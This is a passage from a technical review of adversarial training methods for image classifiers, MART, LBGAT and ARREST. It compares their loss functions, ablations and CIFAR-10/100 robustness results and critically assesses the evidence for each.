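| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.04 |

MART's attack maximises cross-entropy rather than the KL divergence used in TRADES. In TRADES, x' appears only in the penalty, so the worst x' maximises the penalty. MART also computes the classification loss on x', and its risk requires an x' that the network misclassifies, which a search for maximum disagreement may not find. Wang and colleagues saw no benefit when they tried KL divergence in the attack.

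### Ablations

Wang and colleagues tested the components on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, λ = 6 and 20-step PGD. Removing the soft weight, the KL divergence or both lowered robust accuracy significantly. The soft weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy throughout training. Computing the boosted cross-entropy on x instead of x' caused severe overfitting late in training.

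These experiments are better evidence for the boosted cross-entropy than for the weight 1 − p_y. The weight is below 1, so removing it at a fixed λ also strengthens the whole penalty, and a network without it might do better at a smaller λ. The MART paper also reports a test that applied the weighted penalty to 0%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images, and robust accuracy rose steadily with that share. Because the images were chosen at random, the test shows only that the penalty helps, although the paper presents it as support for treating misclassified images differently.

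The MART paper also varied λ from 0.5 to 50 and found MART more stable than TRADES. Part of this stability follows from the formula, because MART's weight shrinks the penalty for most images, so the same λ has a milder effect than in TRADES.

### Main results and unlabelled data

The main comparison uses WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. CW is an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's that optimises the margin between classes instead of the cross-entropy. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, which came just after the first learning-rate cut, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training.

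| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD, best | 20-step PGD, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

Under PGD, MART leads TRADES by 2.2 points at the best checkpoint and 4.2 at the last, so about half of its lead at the last checkpoint comes from overfitting less. Under AutoAttack, however, MART did worse than TRADES in later reruns with WideResNets on CIFAR-10.

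The gain was smaller on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, where MART reached 96.48% under 20-step PGD and TRADES reached 94.58%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harder dataset leaves more misclassified images for the penalty to act on. That explanation fits their hypothesis but is not a test of it.

MART is easy to extend to unlabelled images by using its loss in place of the TRADES loss in robust self-training. The images labelled by a first network get a separate weight. Wang and colleagues compared this version with the original robust self-training and with UAT++, a similar method that combines adversarial cross-entropy with an unweighted KL penalty.

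| Network and unlabelled images | Method | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-8, 100,000 | UAT++ | 86.04% | 59.41% |
| | Robust self-training | 88.24% | 59.60% |
| | MART | 86.68% | 61.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 500,000 | UAT++ | 86.21% | 62.76% |
| | Robust self-training | 89.70% | 63.10% |
| | MART | 86.30% | 65.04% |

With 500,000 images, MART gains 1.9 points of robust accuracy over robust self-training but loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy, a net loss for anyone who values the two equally. One possible problem is that some assigned labels are wrong. When the network correctly disagrees with a wrong label, p_y is low, so MART gives that image a high weight.

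### No term for clean labels

An obvious objection to MART is that no term trains the network directly to give the correct label to x. TRADES has the clean cross-entropy for this. In the original results, the omission seems to cost nothing, since MART and TRADES have almost the same clean accuracy. Two later papers found a clear gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, averaged five runs of each method, and Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, averaged three. Their clean accuracies were:

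| Source | Dataset and network | AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.86% | 84.00% | 82.28% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.80% | 86.36% | 84.76% |
| Yang, Kong and Kim | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.02% | 85.86% | 83.17% |
| Yang, Kong and Kim | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.20% | 62.23% | 59.76% |

MART comes last every time, 1.6 to 2.7 points behind TRADES. Its lack of a term for clean labels may explain that gap, but AT also lacks one and usually comes first. The gap between MART and AT must therefore come from something MART adds, either the margin term or the penalty.

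The clean label still has some effect in MART through the weight 1 − p_y, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, so training can reduce the loss by raising p_y. This upward push on p_y is proportional to the KL divergence and vanishes when the clean and adversarial predictions agree. In the three-class example, it is weaker than the KL term's pull on the clean prediction towards the adversarial one, so the penalty as a whole lowers the clean score of the correct class.

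Yang, Kong and Kim put the classification loss back on the clean image. Their method, ARoW (Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization), reached 87.65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, 4.5 points more than MART. ARoW also uses label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes. Without it, ARoW still reached 86.83%. The comparison is not fully like for like, because MART worked poorly with the weight decay used for the other methods and was given a smaller one. The gap is still large enough to support the objection, and it shows that putting the classification loss on the clean image doesn't have to cause the overfitting seen in MART's own ablation.

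### Later reweighting methods

Like MART, ARoW weights the KL penalty, but it uses 1 − q_y instead of 1 − p_y, so the weight depends on the adversarial prediction. Yang, Kong and Kim object that MART's weight has no theoretical basis, and they derive theirs from the boundary error. An image counts towards that error only if its adversarial prediction is wrong, so its q_y is at most one half.

The same reasoning can start from the clean prediction, which must be correct for a boundary error to occur. The weight is then p_y, the opposite of MART's. Yang, Kong and Kim call this variant CoW (Confidence Weighted regularization). Their proof assumes that a correct prediction always has a probability above one half, which is true only for two classes. With ten classes, the constant in the bound has to be 10 instead of 2, but the weight still increases with p_y.

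Apart from constant factors, the three methods weight the penalty like this:

| Image | Correct class, clean → adversarial | MART | ARoW | CoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.95 → 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Right until attacked | 0.70 → 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Wrong from the start | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

ARoW beat TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points under AutoAttack. CoW, with 88.53% clean accuracy, was only slightly worse than ARoW and beat MART under three of the four attacks in AutoAttack. If opposite weights both work, the direction of the weight probably matters less than it appeared to in the pilot experiment.

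Yang, Kong and Kim also counted the test images each network classified correctly under AutoAttack, grouped by the probability an AT network gave the correct class on the clean image. Where that probability was between 0.3 and 0.5, MART got 78 images right and CoW got 59. Where it was above 0.7, MART got 4,958 right and CoW got 5,072. MART's emphasis on uncertain images seems to help with those images, but there are far fewer of them than confident ones, and its gain of 19 is smaller than its loss of 114 in the confident group.

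Other methods weight the classification loss instead of the penalty. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, propose GAIRAT, which multiplies the cross-entropy on x' by a weight that depends on how many PGD steps it takes to fool the network. In a basic version with ten steps, an image that fools the network after two steps has a weight of 0.998 before normalisation, and one that takes eight has a weight of 0.002. Wang, Liu and colleagues object that the step count takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. For one image, 50 PGD steps did not fool the network, but an attack with momentum did so after about 15. Their method, MAIL, gives more weight to images with a smaller margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class.

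They tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

| Training | Weighted term | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | None | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | Cross-entropy on x' | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL with AT | Cross-entropy on x' | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | None | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | KL divergence | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

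Weighting the cross-entropy raised accuracy by about six points under PGD but not at all under AutoAttack, where GAIRAT lost more than eleven points. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks. Weighting the KL divergence by margin improved the AutoAttack score but lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. This supports weighting the penalty, as MART does, although the choice of weight also matters, since TRADES weighted by GAIRAT's step count scored only 44.40% under AutoAttack. Adding MAIL's weights to MART raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered the AutoAttack score by 1.2 points.

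Researchers have recently been more cautious about emphasising hard images. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives them smaller weights within each batch, and warns that if these weights fall too steeply, the easiest images dominate training. Lee and colleagues keep every image but smooth its label in proportion to its difficulty, to reduce memorisation of the hardest ones. Combined with MART, this raised robust accuracy from 52.19% to 53.18% under Adaptive Auto Attack, an automated attack with adaptive starting points, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 83.8%.

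## LBGAT: guidance from a second network trained on clean images

TRADES and MART both compare the network's response to x' with its response to x, so the target can only be as good as the network being trained. LBGAT, short for "Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training", takes the target from a second network, the teacher, which processes only clean images. The student, which has to withstand attacks, learns to give x' the logits that the teacher gives x.

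### What the teacher's logits add to the label

A network with standard training separates clean images well. In Cui and colleagues' view, its logits "embed the most discriminative features of natural data", in particular a decision boundary that generalises to new images. AT shifts the boundary to accommodate x' and leaves some clean images on the wrong side. A student that copies the teacher's logits should learn the better boundary.

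Logits also carry information that a label lacks. The label of a cat picture is just "cat", but a teacher that gives cat, dog and truck the logits (3, 1, 0) also ranks dog above truck. A student that matches all three values learns something about how the classes relate.

Separate evidence suggests that adversarial training disturbs relations between images. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*, classified CIFAR-100 test images by the labels of their 30 nearest neighbours among the training images, measured in the penultimate layer. This method correctly classified 77.07% of clean images after standard training, 57.17% after AT and 52.57% after TRADES. Adding LBGAT to TRADES raised the figure to 61.06%, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the figure by a point. The scores also lie within four points of each network's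 ordinary clean accuracy, so they may measure little more than that accuracy. They show that the features get worse along with clean accuracy, but they don't establish whether either causes the other.

### The fixed teacher

The simpler version of the method is BGAT, without the "Learnable". Cui and colleagues first train the teacher on clean images and freeze it. They then train the student from random weights to minimise

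loss = MSE( s(x'), t(x) )

Here s and t are the student's and teacher's logits, and MSE (mean squared error) is the squared difference averaged over classes. The student has no label loss of its own, so labels affect it only through the teacher's logits and the attack.

A frozen teacher's targets stay fixed even if the student cannot match them under attack. Cui and colleagues suspected that the best decision boundary for clean images might not be the best one for robustness, so they let the teacher change during training.

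### The learnable teacher

In LBGAT, both networks start from random weights and train together on

loss = MSE( s(x'), t(x) ) + CE( softmax(t(x)), y )

The second term has an adjustable weight, which Cui and colleagues set to 1. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Read a batch of images x with their labels y.
2. Run PGD with the images and labels to produce x'. The settings are those of TRADES.
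3. Pass x through the teacher and x' through the student.
4. Compute the teacher's cross-entropy on x and the mean squared error between the two sets of logits.
5. Add the two losses and update both networks.

The cross-entropy doesn't depend on the student's weights, so only the matching loss trains the student, while both losses train the teacher. Only the student is used after training. As in AT, its weight updates never involve its output on clean images.

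Suppose the teacher's logits for a clean image are (3, 1, 0), with the first class correct, and the student's logits for the attacked copy are (1.2, 1.4, −0.2), so the student classifies it as the second class. The logits differ by 1.8, −0.4 and 0.2, so the mean squared error is (3.24 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 3 = 1.147. The teacher's probability for the correct class is 0.844, so its cross-entropy is 0.170. The total loss is 1.147 + 0.170 = 1.317.

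The update raises the student's first logit towards 3, as intended, but it also lowers the teacher's. On the teacher's first logit, the matching loss has a gradient of 1.2, while the label loss has a gradient of only 0.156 in the opposite direction. If the student's logits stayed fixed and the teacher's could move freely for this one image, the teacher's would settle near (1.75, 0.97, −0.32). The teacher would still classify the image correctly, but less confidently, with a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.84. In exchange, the student would have a much closer target. This is roughly what Cui and colleagues mean by a "robustness-friendly" boundary.

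The second network adds little to the training time because the slow part of training is the attack, which doesn't use that network. Mi and colleagues timed one epoch with a WideResNet-34-10 student and a ResNet-18 teacher. AT took 821 seconds alone and 848 with LBGAT.

### Whether the teacher should adapt to the student

Cui and colleagues compared both versions with AT, using WideResNet-34-10 as the student and 20-step PGD as the attack. Each figure is the average of two runs.

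| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
| BGAT | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| LBGAT | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |

Both versions beat AT on both measures. On CIFAR-100, the version with the learnable teacher has 1.4 points lower clean accuracy than the other version, but 4.1 points higher accuracy under PGD. When Cui and colleagues add adversarial logit pairing, LBGAT also loses 0.8 points of clean accuracy and gains 4.0 points under PGD.

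The comparison changes both the teacher's architecture and whether the teacher is learnable. BGAT's teacher is an ensemble of a WideResNet and an InceptionResNetV2, while LBGAT's is a single ResNet-18. A large ensemble may well supply targets that are better for clean images but harder to match under attack, which would produce the same pattern even if both teachers were frozen. The table is therefore much stronger evidence for guidance from a clean-trained network than for making that network learnable.

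Mi and colleagues argue against letting the student influence the teacher, since adversarial examples then affect the teacher too. Their own method, TRAIN, also trains two networks side by side, but the teacher follows only its label loss. The student doesn't copy logits. For each pair of images in a batch, the method estimates from the cosine similarity of their features how likely one is to be the other's neighbour, and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's estimates. On CIFAR-100 with AT, they tried this with and without updates from the matching loss to the teacher:

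| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 60.44% | 24.81% |
| AT with TRAIN, matching loss updates both networks | 62.10% | 25.78% |
| AT with TRAIN, matching loss updates only the student | 66.39% | 25.81% |

Here the independent teacher has 4.3 points higher clean accuracy and is no less accurate under attack. The result doesn't carry over directly to LBGAT, which Mi and colleagues say is hard to optimise with an independent teacher because the two networks differ so much. Matching exact logits is probably harder for a student than matching which images are neighbours, so a teacher that adapts to the student is more useful in LBGAT.

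### Squared error and the missing label loss

Mean squared error on logits is stricter than KL divergence, which does not change when all logits shift by the same amount. In the worked example, adding 5 to each of the student's logits would raise the mean squared error from 1.147 to 20.8.

In ordinary distillation, without attacks, the stricter measure seems to work better. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that students did better with squared error between logits than with KL divergence. A possible reason comes from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by LBGAT's first author. It proves that KL divergence has the same gradients as the sum of two losses: a weighted squared error on the logit differences between pairs of classes, and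 a cross-entropy with the first network's probabilities as the target. The squared error sends gradients only to the first network, normally the teacher, so it has no effect if the teacher is frozen.

When Cui, Tian and colleagues also let the squared part of KL divergence update the student, accuracy in a distillation test on ImageNet rose from 71.03% to 71.80%. The same change in a TRADES-style method on CIFAR-100 raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 30.20% to 30.42%. If KL divergence replaced squared error, BGAT would lose the squared part altogether, and in LBGAT that part would update only the teacher. This favours squared error in principle, but the 0.2-point gain on CIFAR-100 is too small to explain much of LBGAT's advantage. Waseda and colleagues also came close to LBGAT's results on CIFAR-10 with a KL penalty inside a single network.

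The missing label loss has a clearer effect. Cui and colleagues tested the learnable version on CIFAR-10 with and without a cross-entropy term for the student:

| Student's label loss | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 88.35% | 55.50% |
| Absent | 88.22% | 57.55% |

Leaving out the student's cross-entropy loss raises accuracy under PGD by 2 points and barely lowers clean accuracy. Cui and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the boundary more fully when nothing else guides it. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit grows, so in the worked example it pushes the student's first logit past 3, while the matching loss pulls it back.

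Mi and colleagues kept the label loss when they combined LBGAT with AT. On CIFAR-100 they obtained 61.01% clean accuracy and 30.10% under PGD, well below the original 66.29% and 34.30%. Other implementation differences may account for some of this gap, but its direction is consistent with the ablation.

### What α means

Most published LBGAT scores carry a label such as "LBGAT+TRADES (α=0)", which is easy to misread. To combine the methods, Cui and colleagues replace TRADES's clean cross-entropy with the LBGAT loss and keep the KL penalty on the student:

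loss = MSE( s(x'), t(x) ) + CE( softmax(t(x)), y ) + α · KL( q‖p )

Here p and q are the student's probabilities for x and x', and α plays the part that β plays in TRADES. With α = 0 the penalty disappears, and what remains is exactly the loss of plain LBGAT. Yet the scores differ:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |
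| LBGAT+TRADES (α=0) | 88.22% | 57.55% | 70.03% | 33.01% |
| LBGAT+TRADES (α=6) | 81.98% | 57.78% | 60.43% | 35.50% |

The gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. When Waseda and colleagues trained LBGAT five times on the same architecture, clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.11 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on CIFAR-100, while the gaps here are 1.1 and 3.7 points. On CIFAR-100, BGAT also gains 3.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.5 under PGD when it becomes "BGAT+TRADES (α=0)". LBGAT changes by almost the same amounts, so the teacher is probably not the cause.

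The most likely cause is the attack. LBGAT's algorithm runs PGD with the labels, whereas TRADES's attack maximises disagreement with the clean prediction and uses no label. The equation for the combined method sets α to zero in the training loss but doesn't specify the attack. The released code is partly based on TRADES's code, so the α = 0 runs may well have kept the TRADES attack. The student would then train on different images even though the loss is the same.

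This would also fit the direction of the change on CIFAR-100. If the student misclassifies x, a search for disagreement can push x' towards the correct class, producing an easier training example. The student misclassifies many more images on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. This explanation is an inference from the equations and the scores. Training plain LBGAT with each of the two attacks would test it directly.

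Later comparisons often drop the label and write only "LBGAT". The scores of Waseda and colleagues resemble those for α = 0. Cui, Tian and colleagues list figures for α = 6 on CIFAR-100 and for α = 0 on CIFAR-10, both as "LBGAT". In the version that Mi and colleagues call "TRADES + LBGAT", the student keeps the clean cross-entropy that the original combination removes. "LBGAT" scores are therefore comparable only if the models were trained with the same loss.

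### Results under AutoAttack

Cui and colleagues also tested WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES (β=6) | 84.92% | 52.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT+TRADES (α=0) | 88.22% | 52.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT+TRADES (α=6) | 81.98% | 53.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES (β=6) | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT+TRADES (α=0) | 70.03% | 27.05% |
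| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT+TRADES (α=6) | 60.43% | 29.34% |

The strongest evidence for LBGAT is that with α = 0 it is as robust as TRADES and more accurate on clean images, by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points on CIFAR-100. Its robustness gains over TRADES are only about 0.2 points, smaller than under PGD.

Restoring the KL penalty is a poor trade-off on CIFAR-10, where it lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy falls by 9.6 points and AutoAttack accuracy rises by 2.3. The CIFAR-10 result is similar with a larger student, WideResNet-34-20, where raising α from 0 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 5.1 points and raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9.

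Waseda and colleagues also found a large gain in clean accuracy. Over five runs on CIFAR-100, LBGAT averaged 68.17% clean accuracy and 26.92% under AutoAttack. They also trained a ResNet-18 student, no larger than its teacher, which reached 65.87% clean accuracy and 23.19% under AutoAttack. TRADES with the same network reached 54.74% and 23.60%.

### Whether the clean image follows the adversarial one

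The student does well on x even though its loss depends only on x', which is a little surprising. According to Cui and colleagues, the loss on x cannot exceed the loss on x', because PGD searches the whole perturbation budget for the input with the highest loss, and x lies within that budget. Training the student to classify x' correctly therefore also trains it to classify x correctly.

For a perfect attack on the cross-entropy, the first part is true by definition. The conclusion also follows if the student gives the correct class a probability above one half on x', because that probability must be at least as high on x. Below one half it can fail, for example when the probabilities, with the correct class first, are (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) for x' and (0.42, 0.50, 0.08) for x. The loss is lower on x, 0.868 against 0.916, but the student classifies x' correctly and x wrongly. Moreover, LBGAT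 minimises the squared distance from the student's logits on x' to the teacher's logits, not the cross-entropy, and the x' with the highest cross-entropy need not be the one with the largest distance.

A more basic problem is that the argument does not involve the teacher. It applies equally to AT, so it cannot explain why LBGAT has higher clean accuracy than AT. It is also hard to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' reason for needing a teacher, which is that AT classifies most adversarial examples correctly but misclassifies some clean images.

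On the CIFAR-100 test set, LBGAT with α = 0 classifies 70.03% of clean images correctly but only 27.05% under AutoAttack. On the difference, about 43% of the test set, the student classifies the clean image x correctly but an attack succeeds. Most of its correct answers on clean images therefore can't be a consequence of correct answers on the adversarial images x'.

Waseda and colleagues measured how closely x follows x' inside the student. They computed the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial features in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. If LBGAT worked by pulling the two together, its similarity should be higher than AT's, but it was the lowest of the five methods they compared, which included their own, AR-AT:

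| Training | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.9693 |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 |
| AT | 0.9423 |
| MART | 0.9390 |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 |

This is not a direct test of the argument, because similar features don't guarantee the same predicted class, but it suggests that LBGAT's clean accuracy comes from the content of the teacher's targets rather than from tighter agreement within the student. The difference between the datasets fits this reading. With α = 0, LBGAT's clean accuracy is 1.4 points above AT's on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 points above it on CIFAR-100, where each target includes logits for 99 wrong classes instead of 9. AT also loses more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, so there is more for a teacher to restore.

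## ARREST: finetuning a clean-trained network without losing its features

An LBGAT student starts from random weights and has to learn from its teacher's logits how to classify clean images. In ARREST, short for "AdversaRial finetuning with REpresentation conSTraint", the student starts as an exact copy of a network with standard training, so it already classifies clean images well and only has to gain robustness. Two further components limit how much its features change during finetuning.

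### The diagnosis

Suzuki and colleagues attribute AT's loss of clean accuracy to a mismatch between the distributions of clean and adversarial examples, which leads a network trained from scratch on x' to develop features that suit x' better than x. To measure this, they passed clean CIFAR-10 test images through an AT network and a standard one and compared the two latent representations of each image. The cosine similarity was only 0.255, or an angle of about 75°.

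This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If one network has a unit for fur followed by a unit for wheels, and another has the same units in reverse order, they could classify every image alike. Yet a cat would produce the features (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other, with a cosine similarity of zero. Two networks with different random starting weights will generally differ in this way, with or without adversarial training. The comparison doesn't include a second standard network with a new random start, which would have been a useful control.

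Mi and colleagues also found worse features after AT, using their neighbour test, which does not depend on the order of the units, so the diagnosis may well be right. Suzuki and colleagues also plotted the features of 2,000 clean test images in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. The classes were easier to tell apart for ARREST than for AT.

### Adversarial finetuning

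The network first gets 100 epochs of standard training on clean images. Adversarial finetuning (AFT) then copies the resulting weights and continues with AT for 20 epochs, using PGD with 10 steps of size 2/255 and the usual budget of 8/255.

The learning rate for finetuning starts at 0.025, a quarter of the initial rate for standard training. It drops to 0.02 at epoch 11 and then halves every two epochs. Small steps keep the weights closer to their starting point, but nothing in this stage explicitly constrains the network to keep its old features.

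Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong had already used adversarial finetuning to shorten training, and ARREST shortens it too. *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports training times for several methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ARREST took 1,310 seconds, including 590 for the standard training, while AT took 4,440 and TRADES 6,360, at 120 epochs each.

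### The penalty on features

The second component is representation-guided knowledge distillation (RGKD). A frozen copy of the standard network processes the clean image, and the student learns to give x' similar features. The loss is

loss = CE( f(x'), y ) + λ · d( h(x'), h_s(x) )

where h and h_s compute the latent representations in the student f and in the frozen network. The distance d is the cosine distance with an absolute value around the dot product, which makes no difference when all activations are zero or positive. Suzuki and colleagues set λ to 50. The choice of distance matters little, since squared and absolute differences gave results within about 0.2 points on both clean and AutoAttack accuracy.

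ARREST takes the representation just before global pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. In WideResNet-34-10, this representation has 640 features at 8 by 8 positions, or 40,960 numbers per image. The student therefore has to reproduce where each feature occurs as well as how strongly. ARREST and LBGAT differ on whether to use features or logits as targets.

ARREST also keeps the label loss that LBGAT removes from the student. Because the other network is frozen, only the student can adjust.

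The penalty includes the student's features of x' but not of x, so the student's clean features can still drift from the originals during finetuning.

### Noisy replay

The third component, noisy replay (NR), checks for this drift. It adapts replay, a common remedy in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. Replay mixes some data from the earlier task into training for the new one. Here the earlier task is classifying clean images and the new one is classifying adversarial examples.

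For each image, ARREST measures the drift

a = d( h(x), h_s(x) )

and compares it with a threshold τ. If the drift exceeds τ, the image gets uniform random noise instead of an attack. Each pixel value then changes by a random amount between −ε and ε.

The full procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, is:

1. Copy the weights of the standard network into the student, and keep a frozen copy.
2. Read a batch of images with their labels.
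3. Compute the drift a for each image.
4. If a ≤ τ, run PGD on the image. If a > τ, add random noise to it.
5. Compute the loss above, with the attacked or noisy image in place of x' in both terms.
6. Average over the batch, update the student and return to step 2.

Finetuning begins with attacks only, because the two networks are still identical and the drift is zero for every image. Noise replaces attacks as the features move. Suzuki and colleagues used replay only in the first ten of the 20 finetuning epochs, because this lost the least robustness. In the last ten, every image gets an attack again.

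They write the threshold as an angle, with τ = 1 − cos φ. Suppose the frozen network gives a clean image the features (1, 0) and the student now gives it (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, so the drift is 0.2. Whether the image gets an attack depends on φ:

| φ | τ | Input when the drift is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.134 | Noise |
| 37.5° | 0.207 | Attack |
| 45° | 0.293 | Attack |

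At 30°, the student trains on a noisy copy. If the noise barely changes the features, they are still about (0.8, 0.6), and the penalty is 50 × 0.2 = 10. With a probability of 0.7 for the correct class, the cross-entropy adds only 0.357. Reducing the penalty turns the copy's features back towards (1, 0), and the clean features turn back too because the copy is nearly identical to x.

At 37.5°, PGD runs instead and might produce an x' with the features (0.6, 0.8). The distance is then 0.4 and the penalty is 20. This update turns the features of x' towards (1, 0), but affects those of x only indirectly.

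### Why the replayed images need noise

Suzuki and colleagues found that replaying noisy images during finetuning raised robust accuracy. Replaying clean images, the obvious choice for restoring clean features, kept clean accuracy high but did not improve robust accuracy at all.

Their explanation is again the distribution mismatch. A mixture of clean and adversarial images is hard to optimise for, and the network ends up with suitable features only for the clean ones. Noisy images lie close to clean images but slightly towards the adversarial ones, which should make the mixture easier to learn. They support this with a UMAP plot of 100 test images of dogs, in which the noisy versions are shifted a little towards the adversarial ones.

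Clean replay clearly fails, but the explanation is less certain. UMAP does not preserve distances reliably, and the plot shows the standard network before finetuning, not the student during it. Zhang and colleagues also found that noise alone provides almost no robustness when they tested the older noise-based penalty. The noisy images in ARREST therefore probably help by interfering less with what the network learns from the attacked ones, though it isn't clear why such a small change makes such a large difference.

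### What each component contributes

Suzuki and colleagues tested the components separately on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.53% | 95.37% | 0% | 0% |
| AT | 84.71% | 87.14% | 44.19% | 44.04% |
| AFT | 84.08% | 87.54% | 45.36% | 48.74% |
| AFT + RGKD | 85.11% | 88.52% | 46.01% | 50.20% |
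| AFT + NR | 85.52% | 88.94% | 45.29% | 48.63% |
| ARREST | 86.63% | 90.24% | 46.14% | 50.20% |

Finetuning alone barely changes clean accuracy, which falls by 0.6 points on the small network and rises by 0.4 on the large one. It raises AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2 and 4.7 points respectively. The larger gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since the AT score for WideResNet-34-10 comes from a public leaderboard and Waseda and colleagues obtained a higher score, 46.26%, with the same architecture.

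One likely reason for the remaining gain is that 20 epochs leave less time for overfitting. In the MART experiments, AT's accuracy under PGD fell by more than three points between its best checkpoint and its last. Zhou and colleagues found that finetuned networks always performed best in their last epoch.

Adding only the penalty to AFT raises clean accuracy by about one point and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Adding only replay raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points and leaves AutoAttack accuracy about the same. Adding both raises clean accuracy by 2.6 and 2.7 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, so the components don't seem to duplicate each other.

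The row with replay alone is not a pure ablation, because it uses a threshold of 45° instead of ARREST's 30°. Suzuki and colleagues searched from 15° to 75° and found that 30° was not the best setting without the penalty. The drift measurements suggest why:

| Training | Cosine similarity to the standard network | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 0.255 | 0.745 |
| AFT | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| AFT + NR | 0.764 | 0.236 |
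| AFT + RGKD | 0.894 | 0.106 |
| ARREST | 0.901 | 0.099 |

These are averages over clean test images, and drift is one minus the similarity. After AFT alone, the average drift is 0.247, well above the 30° threshold of 0.134. At that threshold, noise would probably replace the attack on most images, leaving the network few attacks to learn from. The penalty brings the average below the threshold, so replay affects only the images that drift unusually far.

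The rise in similarity from 0.255 to 0.901 shows that ARREST preserves the original features, as intended, but it is much less clear that this is why clean accuracy improves. Most of the rise comes from AFT, which starts with the same units in the same order as the standard network and barely changes clean accuracy. Among the finetuned networks, where the order of the units is no longer a problem, the penalty raises the similarity by 0.141 and replay alone raises it by only 0.011, yet replay improves clean accuracy more.

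Replay may improve clean accuracy simply because, when noise replaces an attack, the cross-entropy applies to an almost clean image with its correct label. AT and MART lack this kind of term, and it could help whichever images replay selected. Replacing attacks with noise on randomly chosen images, in the same proportion, would show whether the drift threshold matters.

On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10, Suzuki and colleagues report 73.05% clean accuracy and 24.32% accuracy under AutoAttack for ARREST, compared with 59.59% and 22.86% for their own AT run. The strongest argument for the method is this 13.5-point gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness.

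The ARREST paper acknowledges that the method does not eliminate the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, ARREST is still 5.1 points less accurate on clean images than standard training with the large network and 7.9 points less accurate with the small one. The paper suggests using additional training data to close the gap.

### How the threshold moves the trade-off

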